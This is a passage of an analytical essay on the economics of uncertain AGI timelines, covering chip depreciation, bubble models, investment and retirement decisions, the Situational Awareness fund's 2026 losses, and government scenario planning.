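Software shows the same pattern. In February, Patel asked Amodei why he couldn't see a "renaissance of software". MIT Sloan reported in September that Mert Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but releases of new software by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. Their study suggests that much of the extra code had not become products that people wanted.

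An AI company gets paid when a customer's programmers use its model, even if nobody downloads the software they write. Revenue can therefore arrive well before customers see any benefit, which explains how Anthropic could grow so quickly while McKinsey's profit figure stayed flat. This delay also makes the revenue less secure, because a customer's finance director may pay for two years of experiments and then cancel if profits still haven't improved. An AI company that had bought ten years of capacity could not cancel that purchase.

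### How long the chips keep their value

Data-centre buildings and power connections can last for decades, but people disagree about how long AI chips remain worth using. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that large technology firms were exaggerating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over too many years. He thought two or three years was realistic because Nvidia releases much better chips every year or two. Meta was assuming about five and a half years for most of its servers, and Amazon had shortened its assumption for some servers from six years to five. Nvidia replied that its customers' experience supported four to six years.

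Spreading the cost of chips over fewer years lowers reported profit in each of those years. A company that buys $120 billion of chips records an expense of $20 billion a year if it spreads the cost over six years, or $40 billion a year if it spreads the cost over three.

Buying chips too early also does more harm when they have shorter useful lives. If demand arrives two years after the chips do, the company loses a third of their useful life if they last six years, and two-thirds if they last three.

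Resale value matters for the same reason. If the companies in the example could resell unused capacity for 0.2 per unit, a third of what it cost, the largest safe purchase would rise from 92 to about 118. But companies would mostly be selling chips when demand was disappointing everywhere, and the price could then be close to zero.

Chip rental rates rose after February 2026 even as better chips came out, which is evidence against the view that chips quickly become worthless. Patel argues that better AI models also make old chips more valuable, because a chip can do more profitable work when it runs a more capable model. If that is right, people who expect AGI soon should also expect today's chips to keep their value for longer. But rental rates rose during a shortage, so they are a poor guide to what old chips would be worth if companies had bought too many.

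Anthropic rents most of its capacity, so its suppliers carry much of this risk. Anthropic is taking on more of the risk through Anthropic Direct, a plan to run its own data centres with leased equipment. The leases last five years and will cost $125.2 billion before interest. If the chips are obsolete after three years, Anthropic will still owe two more years of rent.

### What a boom can leave behind

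Overbuilding might be bad for investors but good for everyone else, if the data centres remain useful after prices fall. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, has a model in which this can happen. It starts with AI equipment doing work that people used to do, which moves income towards those who own the equipment. Their saving rises with their wealth, which lowers the long-run interest rate:

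interest rate = ρ / (1 + θW)

W is the owners' wealth, θ is how strongly they want to hold wealth for its own sake, and ρ is their impatience. If ρ is 4%, the rate falls from 4% to 2% as θW rises from zero to one.

A lower interest rate makes it cheaper to maintain a large stock of equipment. The economy can therefore settle in two different conditions, one with little AI equipment and high interest rates, and one with a lot of equipment and low rates. Investors who price everything correctly won't move it from the first to the second. The move requires a period in which they expect too much from AI and pay too much for it, because high prices encourage building:

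growth of the capital stock = ψ ln q − δ

Here q is the market value of equipment divided by the cost of replacing it, ψ is how strongly investment responds to q, and δ is the rate at which equipment wears out or becomes obsolete.

Investors gradually learn that returns are lower than they hoped, and prices fall. If the economy has passed a certain threshold by then, it keeps the extra equipment, and workers earn higher wages but a smaller share of total income. If prices fall too early, the economy returns to where it began. Caballero says in the abstract of the current version that optimism must be large enough and last long enough. His model doesn't give a year or a dollar figure for the threshold, so it can't show whether the present boom has already passed it.

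The dispute over chips also matters here because equipment in Caballero's model has to earn enough to cover interest and depreciation, so chips that become obsolete faster make the high-equipment economy harder to sustain. The comparison with railways is too favourable, because much of the track was still useful decades after its investors had lost their money. If a data centre's chips need replacing every three years, mostly just the building and the power connection last longer.

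How long the boom lasts depends partly on lenders. *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) reported in October that fear and exasperation were growing among those financing it. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) looks at Anthropic's expansion and concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Both could be right, since lenders often become nervous well before they stop lending. Even if the equipment survives a crash, the company that ordered it may not. Caballero's argument is therefore a better reason for a government to tolerate a boom than for Amodei to buy more capacity.

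## Portfolios and long-term plans when the date is disputed

Organisations that don't build AI, such as brickmakers, pension funds and finance ministries, make commitments that run past many of the forecast dates for AGI. They need to work out whether their choice depends on the date, which they can do without settling who is right about it. Often they would make the same choice for different dates.

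### When the date changes the choice

Suppose a firm can spend 100 on a project that pays 14 a year for 15 years, but the payments stop for good if AGI arrives. The firm discounts future income at 5% a year, and h is the yearly hazard rate for AGI. If the income comes in evenly through each year:

value = 14 × (1 − e^(−15 × (0.05 + h))) / (0.05 + h)

The project is worth about 148 with no risk of AGI, 109 at a hazard rate of 5% and 84 at 10%. It breaks even near 6.5%, which puts the median arrival date about 11 years away. People who expect AGI later than that should approve the project and people who expect it sooner should reject it, so two people with different dates should disagree about the project only if their dates fall on opposite sides of the 11-year mark.

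The same method works for real forecasts, whose hazard rates change over time. The values below assume that each forecaster's milestone would end the payments and that the hazard rate is constant between dates with available probabilities.

| Forecast | Median date | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, allowing for no AGI this century | Late 2050s | About 132 |
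| Toby Ord, March 2026 | 2038 | About 109 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, before his change in November | 2030 | About 72 |

Ord's forecast and the median expert's are about twenty years apart, but the firm should go ahead on either. It should not go ahead on Kokotajlo's, and his move to even earlier dates in November doesn't change that. The firm therefore has good reason to study the disagreement between Ord and Kokotajlo, but little reason to study the one between Ord and the expert panel. Someone who holds a range of probabilities can use the same test, and has a difficult choice only if the range includes the break-even point.

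A project's income after AGI can matter more than the date AGI arrives. At a 10% hazard rate, the firm should still go ahead if the project would keep at least 26% of its income after AGI arrives. If it would keep at least 68%, the project would be worth its cost even if AGI arrived tomorrow. A toll bridge might keep that much, but a translation agency probably wouldn't.

Each project also has its own break-even point. One that costs 100 and pays 30 a year for only five years breaks even at an annual hazard rate of about 12.5%, which puts the median arrival of AGI about five and a half years away. A firm that is unsure of the date can favour short projects like this, but it gives up some profit if AGI is late. With no risk of AGI, the five-year project is worth about 133, compared with 148 for the longer one.

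### Why early AGI might not reward shareholders

A fund manager who expects AGI in 2030 might buy shares in AI companies. This works only if the profits from AGI go to companies whose shares the manager can buy, and if the share prices don't already include those profits.

Competition could pass most of the gains to customers. Suppose AI does work worth $5 trillion a year and costs $500 billion a year to run. A company with no rivals could charge close to the full $5 trillion. If five companies had equally good systems, each would undercut the others until prices were close to cost. The world would be about $4.5 trillion a year richer, but hardly any of that would reach shareholders.

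Private investors can also take much of the gain before the public can invest. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, its run rate was around $80 billion. Governments could tax some of the gain or limit what AI companies may sell. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) includes a scenario in which growth accelerates but people don't benefit, because the AI itself captures a growing share of the economy.

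Today's leading companies might not stay ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a hedge fund, expects AI to advance very quickly. Yet Sen reports in *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3* that he warned his investors that superintelligent AI could weaken the advantages of Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple and Tesla.

### AI shares as insurance

People might reasonably buy AI shares even if they expect a poor return, because the shares could pay off just when they lose their jobs to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models share prices based on this idea. AI generated nearly all of the paper. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote a page-and-a-half outline and a set of tests, chose the best of five drafts, and corrected a handful of errors by hand.

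Each year in the model, there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. When one occurs, total consumption rises by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less than before. Dividends from AI shares more than triple, while dividends from other shares rise by 20%. The household can't buy founders' stakes or companies that don't exist yet, though it would like to, so it buys listed AI shares as partial insurance.

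The model assumes that people strongly dislike risk, which makes an extra dollar about three times as valuable to a household that has lost a quarter of its consumption. Households will therefore pay more for each dollar of AI dividends. The last two columns of the table follow from the model's prices and its ordinary growth of 2% a year.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price per dollar of dividends, AI shares | Price per dollar, other shares | Return in a year without a singularity, AI shares | Return, other shares |
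|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10.40 | $9.80 | 11.8% | 12.4% |
| 0.5% | $15.50 | $11.10 | 8.6% | 11.2% |
| 1% | $26.50 | $13.30 | 5.8% | 9.7% |
| 1%, and one in five singularities kills everyone | $20.50 | $12.00 | 7.0% | 10.5% |

If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1%, AI shares return nearly four percentage points a year less than other shares for as long as no singularity comes. This lower return is the price of using AI shares as insurance against a singularity. The risk of extinction makes the insurance less valuable because no one would be alive to collect the payout.

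The evidence that real investors behave this way is thin. The technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but Chen acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect and that higher earnings explain part of the difference. He also says in his preface that the paper's proposition about when households would block AI development is incorrect as written, but the share prices in the table don't depend on it.

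If AI shares can insure people against losing work to AI, they suit some people much better than others. An accountant whose job AI could do has a reason to own some. An Nvidia engineer's salary already depends on the AI boom, so an engineer who also put savings into AI shares could lose both the job and the savings if the boom ended. The insurance fails if competition removes the profits from AI, since AI could then take the accountant's job without making the shares valuable.

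### The case that prices are too high

In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system, warned that share prices seemed stretched, particularly for technology companies focused on AI. It thought the risk of a sharp fall had increased. A month later, Michael Burry criticized how technology firms account for their chips.

AI shares fell twice in 2026 on similar worries. In July, traders questioned heavy spending on data centres that had not produced clear returns. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* attributes the October fall to concerns about high valuations and whether companies could sustain their spending.

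Anthropic's listing illustrates how much profit a high valuation requires. The company was aiming for a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Suppose an investor who buys at that valuation wants to earn 7% a year through the end of 2030, Anthropic pays no dividends before then, and buyers then value it at 25 times its annual profit. Anthropic would need an annual profit of about $73 billion by that date.

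To justify its price with a 25% profit margin, Anthropic would need revenue of about $290 billion in 2030. That is a little over twice the $130 billion analysts expect for 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026). If competition cut the margin to 10%, Anthropic would need about $730 billion. Competition could therefore keep the company from justifying its price even if AI progressed as fast as its investors hoped.

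Aschenbrenner's fund expects Anthropic's run rate to reach between $420 billion and $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027. Either figure would make the price look much more reasonable, but even the lower one is several times the analysts' forecast for that year. (A run rate at the end of a year of fast growth should exceed the year's revenue, though not usually by that much.)

A price can be high because people are buying insurance or because they are inflating a bubble. The returns they expect are better evidence of which is happening, because people accept low returns on insurance but usually expect high ones in a bubble. Aschenbrenner's fund borrowed money several times over to buy AI shares, which very few people would do to buy insurance.

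### What happened to a fund built on early AGI

Aschenbrenner launched the fund in 2024 and named it Situational Awareness after his widely read essay about the future of AI. In March 2026, Fortune interpreted its disclosed holdings as a bet on electricity and computing power rather than on the companies that build AI models.

American funds have to report some of their holdings every quarter, but these filings can mislead. Situational Awareness's filing for 31 March listed $13.7 billion of positions, and put options, which gain value when a share price falls, made up 62% of that. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness unwinds hedge fund with up to $24B* explains that the filing gave the value of the underlying shares, not what the fund had paid for the options. It also omitted the options' expiry dates. An outsider could not tell whether the fund was betting against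 chip companies or protecting itself from a fall.

The fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026, helped by borrowing. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the fund had borrowed $3 to $4 for every $1 of its own. A fund that borrows $3 for every $1 of its own holds $4 of shares, so a 25% fall in their price wipes out its own money.

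In July several of the fund's disclosed holdings fell by more than 35%, while its bets against software companies also lost money. Its banks demanded more collateral, so the fund sold shares to raise cash. The sales pushed prices down further, and the banks demanded more. Rival traders worked out what the fund owned and bet that it would have to keep selling.

Citadel, a much larger investment firm, eventually bought most of the fund's listed shares at more than 10% below the market price. The fund survived with about $10 billion, mostly in private companies, including Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *The Hidden Reason Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Fund Was Forced To Unwind* notes that reports of the fund's earlier size ranged from $20 billion to $45 billion.

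The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the first nine months of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says*. An investment of $100 in January grew to about $539 by the end of June, then fell to $189 by the end of September. Somebody who invested $100 at the end of June had $35 left and would need a gain of 186% to break even.

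The fund's gains and losses didn't test Aschenbrenner's forecast. He still expects "a civilization of alien geniuses" in 2028 unless governments ban AI, according to *「AI股神」旗下基金據報第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成* in the Hong Kong newspaper am730. A few weeks of falling prices almost caused the fund to fail about two years before that date. Its earlier gains aren't strong evidence for 2028 either, since someone who expects AGI in 2045 could also have predicted a shortage of memory chips.

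Investors who borrow to buy AI stocks can lose everything within days, even if they are exactly right about when AGI will arrive. When Anthropic went public, it sold its shares at $83. They reached $115.10 on the first day and fell as low as $73.85 six days later. Anyone who bought at the top with $2 of borrowed money for each $1 of their own would have lost all of their own money.

Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund would still accept volatility but would never again risk its survival. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* says he has nevertheless discussed borrowing again, and that JPMorgan has withdrawn its lending to the fund. In August, *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026) reported that the American markets regulator had sent banks subpoenas about the fund's trading. Such an inquiry doesn't mean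 that the fund did anything wrong.

### Whether people who expect catastrophe should bet on it

Tyler Cowen, an economist who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, has pressed people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe on whether they are betting against the market.

The usual reply is that the bet, like one against government bonds, would have to pay off before the catastrophe. Suppose someone gives extinction by 2035 a 30% chance, and thinks investors would see it coming in a third of those cases. She bets against $100 of shares. If investors panic, the shares halve and she gains $50. If there is no catastrophe, the shares rise by 60% and she loses $60. If extinction comes without warning, the money doesn't matter. Her average result is:

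0.10 × 50 − 0.70 × 60 = −37

She should refuse the bet, although she sincerely believes there is a 30% chance of extinction. She might even buy AI shares, because their price would probably rise as AI became more dangerous.

Another economist, Bryan Caplan, made a better kind of bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030. Yudkowsky can therefore spend the money before the catastrophe he expects, and Caplan is in effect lending at about 5.5% a year after inflation. However, Caplan has to trust Yudkowsky to repay him after 13 years, which would be harder if he had lent $100,000.

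Cowen's challenge is stronger as a question about how people live. If someone says AI will probably kill everyone within five years, but pays as much as possible into a pension and starts a seven-year degree, there is some reason to doubt that they believe their forecast. The same behaviour is much weaker evidence of insincerity in someone who gives extinction a 10% chance, because a 10% chance hardly changes most personal decisions.

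### Whether to save for retirement

A dollar saved at a real interest rate of 3%, about what long-term American inflation-linked bonds paid in August, grows to $2.43 over thirty years. If the saver would value an extra dollar equally now and in retirement, saving is worthwhile unless the chance that the money will be useless by the time they retire is more than 59%. If an employer adds a dollar for every dollar saved, the threshold rises to about 79%.

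These thresholds refer to the chance that AGI brings extinction or abundance for all, not the chance of AGI itself, because only those outcomes would make savings useless. If AGI destroyed wages but left investments valuable, savings would matter even more than they do now.

Suppose someone is certain that AGI will arrive before they retire. They see a 25% chance of extinction and a 25% chance of abundance for all, and in either case their savings would be worth nothing to them. In the remaining 50%, wages collapse and each dollar of savings is worth twice as much to them as it would be without AGI. On average, saving is then as worthwhile as if AGI never came. Someone who puts the chance of a collapse in wages above 50% should save more because of AGI.

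*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how this could happen. In its most extreme scenario, workers' share of American income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030. Nearly one in five people in cognitive occupations, such as management and office work, is unemployed.

The expected date matters more for which accounts people should save in. Money that a worker can't withdraw before age 60 is little help if they lose their job at 45. Someone who expects AGI soon should still take any contribution their employer offers, but keep more of their other savings in accounts that allow early withdrawals, even if they pay more tax. No account protects them completely, since a government facing mass unemployment might tax savings heavily.

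### Hedging towards early arrival

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society prepare more for early AGI than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared if AGI comes early. He thinks people who already work on the risks from AI may be focusing too much on early AGI and neglecting projects that take years to produce results.

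Ord used to think it was too late to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have much effect. But he gives only a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. For a project that needs ten years, his distribution implies about a 43% chance that transformative AI arrives first. That project would have to be about 1.75 times as valuable as one that takes effect immediately to be equally worthwhile.

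A person's best option is often several times better than their next best. Ord therefore guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI. This guess depends on Ord's timeline. Under Kokotajlo's forecast from before November, the book keeps only about half its value, and under Kokotajlo's newer forecast it keeps even less.

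Ord mentions a separate reason to act early. Few people work on AI safety and governance now, so an extra person can probably achieve more today than once the field is crowded. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

Plans for later dates should also assume a different world. By 2035 a burst bubble may have removed today's leading AI companies, China may make much better chips, and the American president after next may be in office. Ord would therefore avoid long-term plans that depend on the people who run governments and companies now. He would also avoid public claims that would discredit the people making them if AGI arrives late.

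Toby Ord draws his examples of successful slow projects from his own work. He helped found Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income and has grown to more than 10,000 members since 2009, and he wrote *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity. Many charities and books fail for reasons unrelated to AI, so looking only at these successes exaggerates the value of waiting. The advice also suits a foundation better than an individual, because a foundation can fund both a two-year project and a ten-year one, while a student has to decide whether to commit to a whole PhD.

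Sarma and colleagues point out that people can justify almost any precaution against early AGI by citing a possible catastrophe. Money spent on preparing isn't available for present problems, and hasty regulation can protect large companies from smaller rivals. They favour measures that would be useful whenever AGI arrives, such as employing officials who can evaluate AI systems.

### Planning with scenarios

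Governments can't wait for forecasters to agree, because they are already setting budgets and pension obligations. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* observes that each of these decisions implies a bet on future growth, whether or not officials realise it. Governments can test a policy against several possible futures.

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) does this for American government debt, using different combinations of faster growth, lost jobs and greater inequality. In *AI Scenarios 2030*, Britain's Government Office for Science built five scenarios from six factors it considered both influential and highly uncertain. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and see how well it would work.

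Korinek and colleagues provide the most detailed figures. Their model calculates AI's effects on the American economy from how much work AI can do, how widely people use it, and how much it replaces workers instead of helping them.

| Result in 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy, compared with no AI | 1.6% larger | 8.3% larger | 32% larger |
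| Economic growth | Less than half a point faster | Not given here | 15% a year |
| Unemployment | A tenth of a point higher | Not given here | Nearly one in five cognitive workers |

In the extreme scenario, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 34% higher. AI could therefore make an electrician richer and an accountant poorer. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults, and the median answers produced results close to those of the substantial-change scenario.

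The three scenarios have no probabilities attached, so a finance ministry can't use them to calculate a policy's average benefit. But it can work out how likely a scenario must be for the policy to be worthwhile. Suppose a standby system for paying unemployed workers costs $2 billion to prepare and would save $40 billion in the extreme scenario. It is worth preparing if that scenario has more than a 5% chance. Officials should therefore prepare the system whether they put the chance at 10% or 60%.

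Scenarios can also give planners false confidence that they have covered the main possibilities. Korinek and colleagues leave out financial crises, catastrophes and rapid advances in robotics. In their model, workers who change occupation immediately earn the full wage of the new one, which seems too optimistic for an accountant who has just become an electrician. A government that prepared only for these scenarios would have no plan for a panic much worse than July's.

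Chen's model includes a more extreme case in which total consumption rises tenfold but the typical household's share falls by 95%, so the household consumes half as much as before. If the government taxed the AI owners' consumption at 30% and paid the revenue to households, the typical household would consume 3.5 times as much as before, even if the government wasted 27% of the money. This is a good argument for designing such payments in advance, but it assumes that the government can still tax the owners after they have become so powerful.

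### Plans that change when the evidence does

Planners can decide in advance what evidence would make them change course, instead of preparing equally for every date. This can also help a firm. Suppose the firm with the 15-year project thinks a 2% hazard rate and a 12% hazard rate are equally likely. The project is worth 130 at the lower rate and 76 at the higher one, so investing now gives an average profit of about 3. If the firm could wait two years and then learn which rate was right, it would invest only at the lower rate, and its average profit would be about 13. If the evidence pointed to the wrong rate 30% of the time, the average profit would be between 6 and 7, still more than from investing immediately.

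Sarma and colleagues recommend basing different policies on different evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. Help for workers can respond to actual changes in jobs and wages. They think research funding should continue even when forecasts change, because stopping and restarting it is costly.

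The evidence may come too late for a government to prepare. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, almost all of the difference between modest and extreme change appears after 2027. A government that waited to see which scenario was happening would have perhaps two years before the extreme one reached its 2030 levels. Better unemployment insurance and large retraining programmes can take years to legislate and set up. The government therefore has to build them beforehand and use the evidence only to decide when to activate them.

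A trigger can also depend on a measurement that stops working. Estimates of METR's 50% time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, so a government that had promised to act at 40 hours would not have known whether to act. Using several measures helps if the plan specifies what to do when they disagree.

Even a clear signal may have no effect. AI has passed professional exams and reached scores that test designers had expected to take years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues therefore prefer to use such indicators in regular reviews, not as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. But a review gives officials another chance to put off a decision, so automatic responses are better for some policies. For example, unemployment payments that rise automatically when enough people lose their jobs don't need a vote during a crisis.

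Automatic responses are more dangerous when they force somebody to sell. The banks that lent to Situational Awareness could demand more collateral whenever its shares fell far enough, and those demands forced it to sell when prices were lowest. A pension fund that promised to sell all its AI shares after a 30% fall would also risk selling at the lowest prices. It could instead promise to stop buying and review its forecast, which would cost little if the fall turned out to mean nothing.
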